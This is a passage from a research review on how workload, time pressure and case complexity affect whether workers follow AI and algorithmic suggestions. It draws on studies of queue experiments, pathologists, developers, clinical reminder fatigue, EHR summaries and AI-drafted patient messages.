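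So the theory gives a firmer prediction about which suggestions people follow than about how many. When several tasks compete for a person's attention, the rate of following wrong suggestions should move closer to the rate of following right ones, because a distracted person is worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

### Load changes the work even without an AI

People worked differently under pressure long before they had AI assistants. Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018), in *Load Effect on Service Times*, review decades of research on queues, from toll booths to hospitals, and conclude that no single reaction to load dominates. They split the time a customer spends in service into parts:

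service time = work content ÷ working speed + delay.

Work content is what has to be done for the customer, and delay is time when nobody is working on the case. Workload can change both, in different directions.

Busy workers sometimes save time by shortening or skipping parts of a task. Back-office staff at a bank spent less time on each order when there were more orders, apparently by skipping steps such as writing up the paperwork afterwards. Toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge cut short their conversations with drivers when traffic backed up. Busy agents may well skip checking an AI's suggestion too, since the customer can't see whether they have checked it. But one of the reviewed studies found no link between the number of patients doctors had and the number of relevant questions they asked or examinations they performed.

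Reactions other than following a suggestion at once take time. A live-chat agent handling several chats keeps each customer waiting, and each additional chat adds more delay than the one before. When she returns to a conversation, she may have to reread it. Handling several chats therefore makes each minute more valuable and, unlike a long queue, also increases the time she needs to answer alone and to check a suggestion. All three changes favour following the suggestion at once, unless she has a reply ready that she can send without rereading the conversation.

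Moderate pressure can also make people try harder. Waiters in one restaurant study put more effort into selling extra dishes as they got more tables, then cut back once the restaurant became very busy. If agents behave the same way, they might check suggestions more carefully as a quiet hour becomes a normal one and stop only when the queue becomes unmanageable. Long stretches of work also cause fatigue. Call-centre agents slowed down the more calls they had taken since their last gap of over an hour, so agents may work quite differently in the first and fourth hours of a rush, even with the same number of customers waiting.

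The research on queues also shows that the effects of a heavy load could easily be mistaken for effects of the AI. If chats get shorter in busy hours after a company installs an assistant, the agents may be hurrying, as they would have done without it. The customers may be behaving differently too. At the New York toll booths, drivers who had waited longer were more likely to have their change ready. To isolate the AI's effect, a researcher has to compare workers with and without it under the same load.

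### Where the predictions conflict

The sharpest disagreement is about whether an assistant reduces a rushed worker's effort. In the cost model, it saves a rushed novice the most work, because she can send a suggestion instead of spending two minutes on her own answer. In *Human and Machine*, it can make a rushed worker do more. The results differ because the novice has to work out the case if she doesn't use the suggestion, while the agent with the refund claims can approve them without reading. An assistant is therefore more likely to add effort in jobs where staff under pressure would otherwise approve cases without reading them, and to save effort where every case needs a written answer. Comparing how long busy workers spend on a case with and without the tool would show which account fits a given job.

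The cost model and the complacency account also predict different changes in checking. Under the cost model, workers skip checks to save time, so they should decide noticeably faster when rushed, whereas complacent workers may take as long as ever and miss more errors. Decision times alone can't distinguish the two, since tired or interrupted workers also slow down, but combined with the follow-when-wrong rate they could help separate deliberate haste from divided attention.

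In the cost model, agents check less and less as their minutes become more valuable, while the restaurant study suggests a rise followed by a fall. Ni and colleagues' regression estimates a single effect for each additional open chat. If usage rises up to three chats and then falls, that estimate could be close to zero.

A weakness of the cost model is that it can explain a rise in following, a fall, or no change, depending on the numbers chosen. It can be tested only if researchers first measure how quickly and accurately workers answer without the assistant. The model then predicts that, under time pressure, slow workers will follow more suggestions and fast workers with ready answers will follow fewer. Experiments that vary time pressure directly would test this best.

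## Do busier workers follow more suggestions?

In most recent experiments, people relied more on an algorithm or an AI when they were short of time, although the increase in one was very small. Workplace studies are less consistent. Doctors with more visits per year were no more or less likely to accept computerised reminders, and workers in two other jobs resisted suggestions that gave them more to do. Whether following a suggestion is quicker than ignoring it seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies.

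### Jokes for a queue of customers

The experiment that most resembles a busy service desk is in *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026), where participants recommended jokes to simulated customers who arrived one after another. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's research summary, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, then tried to pick one the customer would enjoy from eight others. The algorithm made its own pick from the same four ratings, using a database of other people's tastes. Participants therefore had no information about a customer that the algorithm lacked, whereas an agent dealing with a real customer often has some.

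Participants had a good algorithm, a worse one or none, and the researchers also varied how fast customers arrived. Under high load, customers joined the queue at irregular intervals, one every eight seconds on average, in five rounds of five minutes each. Someone who spends ten seconds on each customer can serve at most 30 in a round, but 37 or 38 usually arrive, so the queue grows to about seven people by the end.

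Participants earned $5 for taking part, plus a payment for each customer that depended on how much the customer liked the joke and how quickly it came. Snyder and colleagues told participants that a customer who got a joke after 23.5 seconds and rated it 6.5 would earn them 16 cents. The wait included time in the queue, so a participant who spent longer on one customer earned less from everyone behind. Participants earned nothing for customers still waiting when the round ended.

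Participants see the algorithm's pick only if they press a button, which also selects it. A second click submits it. Choosing a joke without the algorithm also takes two clicks, but it requires more thinking. Participants can work out their own answer before pressing the button and then compare, or press it before looking at the customer's ratings.

Participants were more willing to use the advice when the load was high and when the algorithm was good. But only those with both a good algorithm and a high load got through customers faster than people who had no algorithm. The others didn't speed up, even though they would have earned more by doing so.

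A participant who works out an answer, looks at the algorithm's pick and then wonders which is better has done more work than someone with no algorithm. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, from the journal issue that includes the study, describes reliance as a range from careful consultation to automatic defaulting. Busy participants with the good algorithm moved towards defaulting, and they worked especially fast in the later rounds, when they increasingly just took the algorithm's pick. Two workers with the same usage rate could therefore be at opposite ends of that range, with only the one who defaults saving time.

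Whether defaulting helps depends on the algorithm. Participants with the good algorithm made better recommendations than people working without one, while those with the worse algorithm did slightly worse. If a rush makes staff rely more on a poor tool, the quality of their work could therefore fall.

Part of the effect of load in this experiment may come from faster learning rather than pressure. In an earlier working paper on the same question, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) found that participants relied very little on the algorithm overall and that the effect of load grew over time. They attribute this growth to experience, since people with more customers had more chances to try the algorithm and see how it did. If so, agents who have already used an assistant for months would have less left to learn and might react less to a busy hour. Comparing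 participants after they had served the same number of customers, for example at each person's fiftieth, could separate the effect of learning from that of pressure.

Following suggestions may also be easier in this setting than in a workplace, because nobody complains about a bad joke or appeals to a supervisor. Few studies have varied a queue in this way. *What's in a Queue?* (2026), another queue experiment, cites a series of studies for the claim that workers speed up when the system is busy, but only Snyder and colleagues for the claim that they rely more on algorithmic advice. It also mentions a finding that busy workers pass more requests to colleagues when they can, and taking an algorithm's answer may be another way of handing work over.

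### A countdown and a deadline

Other researchers create pressure with a time limit. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, and asked them what percentage of the cells in each image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Participants judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

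The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|AI − final| + |final − first|).

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). At these averages, a pathologist who estimated 30% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would give a final answer of 39.6% without the countdown and 40.8% with it. Each step up the experience scale, for instance from 5–10 years in the field to 10–15, was associated with a drop of 0.06 in reliance, about the same size as the countdown's effect.

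Some of that small difference might be random variation rather than reliance. The two estimates were two weeks apart, and even a pathologist who ignores the AI won't give exactly the same number twice. Suppose she says 30% the first time and 40% the second, without looking at the AI's 60%. The formula gives her a reliance of 10 ÷ (20 + 10), or 0.33, as if she had followed the AI. People in a hurry probably vary more. When the pathologists worked alone, their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression in which the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, but the regression has a similar weakness. If a pathologist's first estimate is a noisier measure of her opinion, the AI's estimate will seem to explain more of her final answer.

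The countdown did not make harmful switches more frequent. The researchers counted how often a pathologist who had been on the right side of an important threshold, 25% tumour cells, ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes such errors more severe, but with 19 cases in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

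Time pressure had a larger effect on programmers. For *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded each developer's screen and keystrokes, divided the work into steps, and had the language model GPT-5.2 estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that the developer avoided. For example, a developer who takes 150 steps to do what would otherwise take 250 has a score of 0.4.

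The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit. Sessions in the four-hour group were only slightly longer, at 176 steps compared with 150, so the averages imply that this group avoided roughly 80 steps and the one-hour group roughly 120. The extra work that people with four hours did themselves therefore explains only part of the difference in scores.

Pressure also changed what developers did with the AI's output:

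| Share of interactions with the AI's output | One-hour limit | Four-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reused it directly, with little or no change | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| Rejected it and did the step themselves | 15.6% | 22.8% |

Under the labels used for customer-service agents, full adherence roughly doubled and outright rejection fell by about a third. GPT-5.2 also assigned these labels, which matched those of human judges about 80% of the time.

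The study is weaker evidence on time pressure than it appears, because Padmakumar and colleagues designed it to test their score. They took it as known that deadlines increase reliance, and treated the difference between the groups as evidence that the score works. If they had found no difference, they might well have concluded that the score was flawed. The simpler measures they compared it with didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the difference in the share of code that came from AI was close to significant (15% with one hour and 5% with four, p = 0.072).

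The two papers also describe the earlier evidence differently: Padmakumar and colleagues call it robust, while Rosbach and colleagues call it mixed, citing a 2008 study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and a 2022 study in which people relied on it less when time was critical. More recent results mostly show people relying more on automation under pressure. Besides the two papers' own studies and the joke experiment, there is a 2025 experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher, cited by Padmakumar and colleagues, in which time pressure made people rely more on automation when matching faces.

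Time limits and queues put different kinds of pressure on people, though. In a queue, each minute spent on one case delays the others, but the worker can still decide to spend three minutes on a difficult one. With a ten-second countdown, nobody can do a check that takes a minute. A rise in following under those conditions is therefore weak evidence of how workers trade time against accuracy when they are free to choose. Rosbach and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment, since pathologists usually rush because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit.

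### When following means extra work

In all of these experiments, people could save effort by following the advice. In many jobs they can't, because the advice is to do something extra.

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports a field experiment with a company that operates drinks vending machines in Japan. An algorithm advised workers which products to stock in each machine. The workers had a financial reason to increase sales, but on average they were reluctant to follow the advice. Their main reason was the extra work, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Following the advice presumably meant replacing some products instead of refilling the machine with the same drinks. The best performers were the most likely to ignore the advice.

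Kawaguchi's experiment varied the advice but not how busy workers were, so it shows why a busy worker might resist advice but not that busyness caused the resistance. When workers adopted the algorithm's advice, they avoided the machines with the most traffic and concentrated on those with volatile sales, which hints that busyness did cause resistance. But busy machines may have been more trouble to rearrange, or cautious workers may not have wanted to experiment on machines that bring in more money. Kawaguchi did not randomise these differences between machines, so the result can't separate the explanations.

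Garcia and colleagues (2025), summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, found a similar pattern among hotel managers. The managers received price recommendations from an algorithm but could leave prices alone with almost no effort. They changed prices too rarely and lost revenue, even though they had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

A single tool can save work on some tasks and add it on others. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 people who answer calls for a power company in southern China. The AI assistant these workers use transcribes each call, drafts a written record, fills in parts of a form and labels the customer's emotions. Their opinions varied widely from one function to another.

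- The transcript saves them from having to remember addresses and phone numbers. One person scrolled back through it to find a customer's address and said he couldn't do without it.
- The draft record is often too long. Another said that by the time she had trimmed it, she might have been quicker typing a sentence or two herself.
- The emotion labels add nothing for most of them, because they can hear whether a customer is angry. They ignore the labels.

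Qin and colleagues report that redundant or inaccurate content felt like a frustrating interruption when workload or stress was high. During a rush, the same person might therefore use the transcript more and the draft less on the same call. The assistant's overall usage rate would combine the two, so it could stay flat even if both changed.

The form shows a third possibility, in which accepting the assistant's entries is quicker than correcting them. When an employee clicks on the address field, the assistant opens a window with a suggested address and also fills in which local unit should handle the job. To correct a mistake, the employee has to go back through the same window. One employee said that accepting the defaults without checking would produce many errors. Employers should probably worry about this part of the tool most in a busy hour, though neither the interviews nor any logs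 show how often staff skip the check. The study covers 13 people at one site, and Qin and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the assistant increases or reduces the overall psychological burden under different workloads.

### When the suggestions are the workload

Doctors have had computerised suggestions for much longer than customer-service agents have, and many doctors ignore most of them. Researchers call this alert fatigue, but they disagree about its cause. One explanation is overload: clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. Another is that people gradually stop reacting to alerts they see often.

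*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. The data cover January 2010 to June 2013 and include 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine or a diabetes test. Fixed rules about a patient's age, sex and diagnoses triggered the reminders, so the results may not carry over to modern AI assistants. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders.

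Clinicians with more visits per year were no more or less likely to accept reminders. Those above the median accepted 21.8%, and those below it accepted 20.6%. The number of reminders per visit mattered much more. After adjustment for other differences, including how many illnesses a clinician's patients had, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate.

That is a relative fall, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would go to 14%. A fall of this size is enough to cancel the benefit of sending more reminders. With three reminders per visit and a 20% acceptance rate, a clinician accepts an average of 0.6 reminders per visit. With four reminders and a 14% rate, the average is 0.56. If the difference between clinicians also describes what happens when one clinician gets more reminders, adding a fourth would slightly reduce the total accepted, because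 the clinician would accept fewer of the other three.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. The researchers compared clinicians with one another, and those who get more reminders may differ in ways that the records don't capture. Overload alone also doesn't explain why clinicians who got more warnings about drug interactions and allergies per visit accepted more of the reminders about recommended care. Ancker and colleagues did not expect this result and suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients explains it. They also cite an earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

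Repetition may matter more than the number of reminders. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, where the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. Clinicians who rejected a reminder the first time rejected later copies 87.9% of the time. This seems sensible, since a patient who didn't want a flu vaccine in October probably still doesn't want one in November.

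By contrast, clinicians didn't seem to tire of a reminder just because it was no longer new. The researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination of older patients, many of whom had probably got the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on.

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia in 2024 and 2025. The doctors named time pressure and information overload among the causes of alert fatigue, and one compared clearing alerts to a game of whack-a-mole. Doctors quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart to look for something else. But some said that an alert they dismissed within seconds could still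 be useful because it prompted a thought. A low acceptance rate can therefore understate how useful alerts are.

A chat assistant is unlikely to cause this kind of overload if it offers one suggestion per case, but it could if it proposes a new reply after every customer message. The number of suggestions would then rise with the number of open chats, and agents might follow a smaller share of them in busy hours simply because they had more to read.

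### Which answer comes first

The effect of time pressure should also depend on whether people see the AI's answer before or after they form their own. Psychologists call the first answer a person considers an anchor, because later judgements tend to stay close to it. Moving away from an anchor takes effort and therefore time.

A 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues tested this with an AI that predicted students' performance. Rosbach and colleagues report that participants with less time were less able to move away from the initial anchor, and that those who knew more about the subject departed more easily from the AI's prediction. When the AI's answer is the anchor, a rushed person will tend to keep it, and a person with more time will follow it less, at least where there are good reasons to disagree.

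The same logic gives the opposite prediction for someone who has already settled on an answer. Her own answer is the anchor, and she needs time to consider that the AI might be right, so more time should make her follow it more often. Staff whose employer asks them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's might therefore follow fewer suggestions, including good ones, when they are rushed.

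The pathology study is a weak test of this second case. Participants gave their own estimates first, but they did so two weeks earlier, and few can have remembered their answers for each of 20 images. When they saw the images again, the AI's number was probably the fresher anchor. Rosbach and colleagues also cite 2022 research on consumers' price judgements in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

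In the joke experiment, participants could choose whether to look at the ratings or the algorithm's pick first, and the queue may have affected them partly by changing that order. A participant with plenty of time can read the four ratings, form a view and then ask for the algorithm's pick as a second opinion, whereas one with seven customers waiting can press the button first and glance at the ratings afterwards, if at all. Pressure would then change which answer serves as the anchor, as well as how hard it is to move away from it. The order in which participants clicked on jokes and on the algorithm's button could partly test this, but it wouldn't reveal answers they had thought of but not clicked.

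Experience complicates this further, because an agent who has handled thousands of refunds may have an answer in mind after reading the customer's first line. For her, the assistant's suggestion is effectively a second opinion even when it appears immediately.

### By the minute or by the year

The studies also measure busyness over very different periods.

| Study | Measure of pressure | Following, compared with ignoring | Did people follow more under pressure? |
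|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues | How often a customer arrives | Quicker, if done without much thought | Yes |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Ten seconds per image | Probably quicker | Slightly |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | One hour or four for a whole task | Much quicker | Yes |
| Ni and colleagues | Chats open when a new one begins | Quicker for some agents | Slightly less |
| Ancker and colleagues | Visits or patients per year | Usually slower | No difference |

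We can learn almost nothing from Ancker and colleagues' yearly totals about how clinicians behave on a busy afternoon. Suppose two doctors each accept 30% of reminders in quiet sessions and 10% in busy ones, and half of each doctor's visits fall in busy sessions. One works two days a week and the other four, so the second has twice as many visits in a year, but both accept 20% of reminders overall. Comparing their yearly totals would show no effect of workload, even though being busy cuts each doctor's acceptance rate by two thirds.

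This could well be a problem in the New York data. In the three full years of the study, the median clinician had between about 1,600 and 1,850 visits a year, or only seven or eight per working day for someone with a full-time job. Many clinicians probably worked at these clinics part-time, in which case their yearly totals mostly reflect how many days they worked. Ancker and colleagues had no information on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking, and list this as a limitation. Their result is evidence that clinicians with large caseloads aren't generally more dismissive of reminders, but it doesn't contradict the finding that people follow more advice when a queue is building up.

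Alibaba's result is harder to reconcile with the joke experiment. In both settings, people could follow the advice with a click or two, saw little of it per customer, and didn't have to commit to an answer first. Yet Alibaba's agents followed the assistant slightly less, not more, when they had more chats open.

The laboratory participants and Alibaba's agents also differ in what they can do without the advice. No participant has a stock answer for which joke a stranger will like, so ignoring the algorithm means reading the ratings and thinking. Some of Alibaba's agents may have had replies ready, and the cost model predicts that such agents will stop using the assistant when they are rushed.

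Load also varies differently in the two studies. In the joke experiment, some people faced a fast queue for the whole session and others a slower one. Participants under high load had 25 minutes to learn that defaulting to a good algorithm was worthwhile, and they defaulted more as the session went on. The Alibaba regression compares the same agent when she has three chats open and when she has two, a change that may last only a few minutes. An agent may not change how she works for so short a time, even if she would during a week-long sales promotion.

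The pathology study is the best suited in this group to testing for an effect of experience, because more than half of its participants had over 15 years in the field. Those participants relied on the AI less than their junior colleagues did. But Rosbach and colleagues analysed experience and time pressure separately, so their published results don't show whether the countdown made experienced participants rely on the AI more, as it did the group on average, or less.

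## Are suggestions followed more on complex cases or on simple ones?

It depends on what makes the case complex. People rely on advice more when they find a question hard, but they tend to rewrite or ignore an AI's suggestion when they know something about the case that the AI doesn't. More of Alibaba's agents said they follow the assistant on complex cases than on simple ones (52.4% against 28.2%), but the option they ticked covered different kinds of complexity.

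### A long history to read

Most of the good evidence on long histories comes from hospitals, because patients' records are so long. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital stays, each with about 580 sentences of notes.

Duke University's health system built a tool called Scout that searches a patient's record, answers questions about it and links each claim to its source. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested it with 20 doctors, nurses and other staff. Each person did ten cases, such as preparing a cancer patient's details for a meeting of specialists. They did five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, and were randomly assigned which to use first.

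The average case took 9.7 minutes without Scout and 6.0 minutes with it, including the wait for Scout's answer. Senior physicians rated the results without knowing which came from Scout users. They scored the Scout results 0.84 points higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and no worse for accuracy or relevance.

Gao and colleagues excluded anyone who already knew the patients, so the trial shows how useful such a tool is to someone new to a case. A doctor who has treated a patient for years has less to look up. But a customer-service agent handling an unfamiliar customer's fourth contact about the same refund is in much the same position as the participants.

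Other studies found smaller savings. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports that 17 clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing records before they had AI summaries, and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards. Clinicians who had spent longest on review saved the most, which fits the idea that summaries help most with long histories. But the study had no comparison group, and clinicians whose initial review times were unusually long would probably have moved towards the average anyway. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, summaries did not significantly reduce the time physicians took to answer questions about a patient's record. Some physicians ignored the summaries entirely after noticing what they took to be minor inaccuracies.

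Even so, 87.5% of the physicians in that study said the summaries would make them faster. A Stanford pilot of AI-written discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay for the patient's other doctors, showed a similar gap. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), burnout fell significantly, but the time saved was modest compared with the effort doctors felt they had saved. So when workers say an AI helps with long files, they may partly mean that the work feels lighter. Some of Alibaba's agents may have meant this too.

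When staff use LLM tools to search health records, they most often ask for summaries. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 people gave one such tool, Scout, over 11 months. About 40% were requests to summarise or synthesise a record, and 16% were requests to find something in it. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries were also the most common use of ChatEHR, Stanford's equivalent.

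Both tools answer only when asked, so these requests show where staff expect help. The logs leave out patients nobody asked about, so they don't show whether staff ask more often about long records than short ones. They also don't show what staff did with the answers.

### What a summary leaves out

Omissions are the most common fault in these summaries. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations (claims that nothing in the record supports) in 147 AI summaries. Their own test on 25 hospital stays found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. This count is generous because it includes any omission that at least one of two physicians confirmed.

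An omission is harder to catch than a false claim because there is nothing on the screen to check. Scout's links let a user verify each claim in a summary, but they don't show what the summary leaves out.

In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read records alongside AI summaries and marked anything important that the summary lacked. They found 50% of the omissions on their own. With software that flagged likely omissions, the share rose to 79%, although this counts everything the software flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed. These figures are rough, since they come from only three clinicians on a test task, but they suggest that people miss many faults in a summary of a long file even when they have the whole record in front of them.

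There is little evidence on how often people check the record in daily work. Stanford's training video tells users to verify what ChatEHR produces, and Shah and colleagues estimate that its summaries contain 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 contradictions of the record per summary. That estimate came from software and may be too high. Gao and colleagues checked a similar program by hand and found support in the record for 11 of the 17 claims it had marked as unsupported.

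Participants in the Duke trial were told to verify their work. Those using Scout still finished well before those using the record system alone, so they can't have reread much of each record. They also rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, though the physicians who marked the work did not. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding information yourself makes you more confident in it. If so, some workers will go back to the file because they feel uneasy, whether or not the summary is wrong.

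Feeling uneasy doesn't always help people find an error. While testing a discharge summary task, Duke's clinicians found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. Yeh and colleagues report that the results looked plausible and that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Duke corrected the problem before anyone used the task on patients.

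A summary can also miss information because of the time span it covers. In May 2026, Scout's users chose to search a patient's entire record in nearly a third of tasks. Duke then phased out that option and replaced it with a two-year window. A typical search of the entire record had cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a search of the last 30 days. A user who doesn't think about the window may assume a two-year summary covers the entire record.

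### A difficult caller is a different problem

In the University of St. Gallen's *Helping Agents Handle Challenging Calls in Contact Centers* (2026), "challenging" calls are those from angry customers, not those with a long history, so the report is not a customer-service version of this research. Spitch, which sells the AI assistant in the study, hosts the report on its website. The researchers say they were responsible for the design, analysis and interpretation.

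Twelve experienced agents at a bank and a health insurer each took one call from an actor playing a friendly customer and one from an actor playing an angry customer. The AI assistant listened in and displayed relevant facts from the company's knowledge base. In the same researchers' online experiment with 103 people, the AI improved performance when the customer was angry but made no reliable difference when the customer was friendly. In a laboratory experiment with 91 people, all facing an angry customer, performance was better and calls were shorter with the AI. These experiments did not measure how often people followed the suggestions.

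The interviews suggest that agents may use long suggestions less on such calls. One agent said she had no time to read the text while listening to the customer, and another wanted no more than one and a half bullet points. So agents may be least able to read a summary on the calls where they most need one. This is probably less of a problem in chat, where an agent can read for a few seconds before answering.

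### A judgement the worker finds hard

Laboratory experiments can vary difficulty directly. In three online experiments published in 2021, about 1,500 people guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and guessed again. A label attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people.

In the first experiment, people moved further towards the advice on hard photographs than on easy ones, with a weight of advice 0.15 higher. Labelling the advice as coming from an algorithm raised this weight by only about 0.04 more on hard photographs than on easy ones, and the other two experiments gave nearly the same figure. Most of the extra reliance on hard photographs was therefore a response to advice in general.

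Earlier experiments on that preference gave conflicting results. In one, difficulty made no difference to it, and in another, people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* (Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter, 2022), a follow-up to the photograph experiments, notes that people depend on algorithms for many problems, sometimes complacently, but mistrust them for others. More recently, *The efficiency-gain illusion* found that people used AI more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. The vending-machine workers in Kawaguchi's experiment took advice mainly where sales were volatile, which fits the same pattern if volatility made their own forecasts less reliable.

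People have a good reason to rely on advice when they are unsure. Suppose a worker and an AI each estimate a number, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the worker's typical error is s and the AI's is a, the most accurate combination gives the AI's answer a weight of

s² ÷ (s² + a²).

If an agent and an AI are both typically two days off when they predict a parcel's arrival, the best weight on the AI's prediction is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. If the parcel is stuck at customs and the agent's typical error grows to four days while the AI's stays at two, the best weight rises to 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. But if the AI's error also grows to four days, the best weight returns to 0.5.

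A hard case justifies more reliance only if it is harder for the worker than for the AI. Workers can tell when they are unsure but usually can't see how uncertain the AI's suggestion is, so they will tend to rely on it too much when a case is hard for both. Overreliance was impossible in the first two photograph experiments because the advice was always exactly right. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number, and people still gave the algorithm extra weight on hard photographs.

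How difficult a task seems to a worker can be a poor guide to how reliable the AI will be on it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, run with the Boston Consulting Group. AI improved their performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about equally difficult.

Doubt may not be the only reason people followed the advice more on hard photographs. Those photographs also took longer, so some people may have accepted the advice to save effort. The photographs also had a correct answer, which a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a torn jacket may not have. The 2021 researchers suggested that people might be less comfortable relying on an algorithm for tasks that involve negotiation or subjective judgement. Their results therefore apply better to a question such as "When will this parcel arrive?" than to such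 a dispute.

### What the worker knows and the AI doesn't

Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. The clinician can start from the draft or write a reply from scratch, much as Alibaba's agents can use or ignore their assistant. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) found that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found that staff in a Dutch hospital chose the draft for 58% of replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that use is generally low in practice and that clinicians nearly always edit the drafts before sending them.

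One reason is that drafts often miss what a clinician would think of. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares AI drafts with real clinicians' replies. Patient Care Online (2026) describes one case from that research. A 32-year-old woman taking acid reflux medicine wrote that she kept feeling sick. The AI's draft suggested changing her diet, while her doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. Her message is short and easy to read, and the draft sounds sensible, but a doctor who thinks of pregnancy would not send that draft.

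Local knowledge can lead people to edit a draft instead of rejecting it. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and one of the doctors' main edits was to adapt them to their own clinic's practices and their patients' expectations. Local knowledge can therefore turn full adherence into partial adherence without lowering the usage rate.

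Clerical messages are simpler than medical ones, but staff may not use more AI drafts for them, because an AI can be worse at simple messages if it can't see the relevant records. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* examined AI replies to 139 general and 62 clerical messages from a model that could see patients' medications but not their clinic notes.

| Part of the reply | Weakness found, general messages | Weakness found, clerical messages |
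|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 40.3% | 53.2% |
| Asking for information | 37.4% | 12.9% |
| Arranging next steps | 18.7% | 21.0% |

On clerical messages, the drafts did better at asking for information, presumably because there was less to ask about, but worse at giving it. If a patient asks whether the doctor has signed a form, a receptionist who can see the form can answer in seconds, while an AI without access to it can only write a polite reply that lacks the answer. TechTarget reports that the New York researchers suggested drafting replies only for certain messages, perhaps basic ones. That would work only for basic messages that the AI has the records to answer.

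These figures describe the quality of drafts, which may affect whether staff use them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared 132 drafts that staff used with 1,438 that they discarded. Software found an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. Among the types of error that were rarer in used drafts, the largest difference was in failing to fully answer the patient's question. Staff therefore followed the AI less where it made more errors, perhaps because they noticed the errors, or perhaps because they used drafts mainly for easy messages, on which the AI makes fewer mistakes.

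### Finding groceries

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, gave a random group of its shoppers a tool that shows where products are in a store and can suggest a route. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine count a batch of orders as complex if it covers more product categories than the median batch. Access to the tool saved about 35 seconds on a simple batch and 88 seconds on a complex one. The tool also helped more when shoppers had a heavy workload.

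These numbers show that the tool was more useful on complex batches, but they don't show that shoppers used it more on those batches. Shoppers had to calibrate their phones before they could get a route, so they didn't always use the tool. Knight and colleagues suspect that shoppers used it more often when they were unsure where things were or didn't know the store well.

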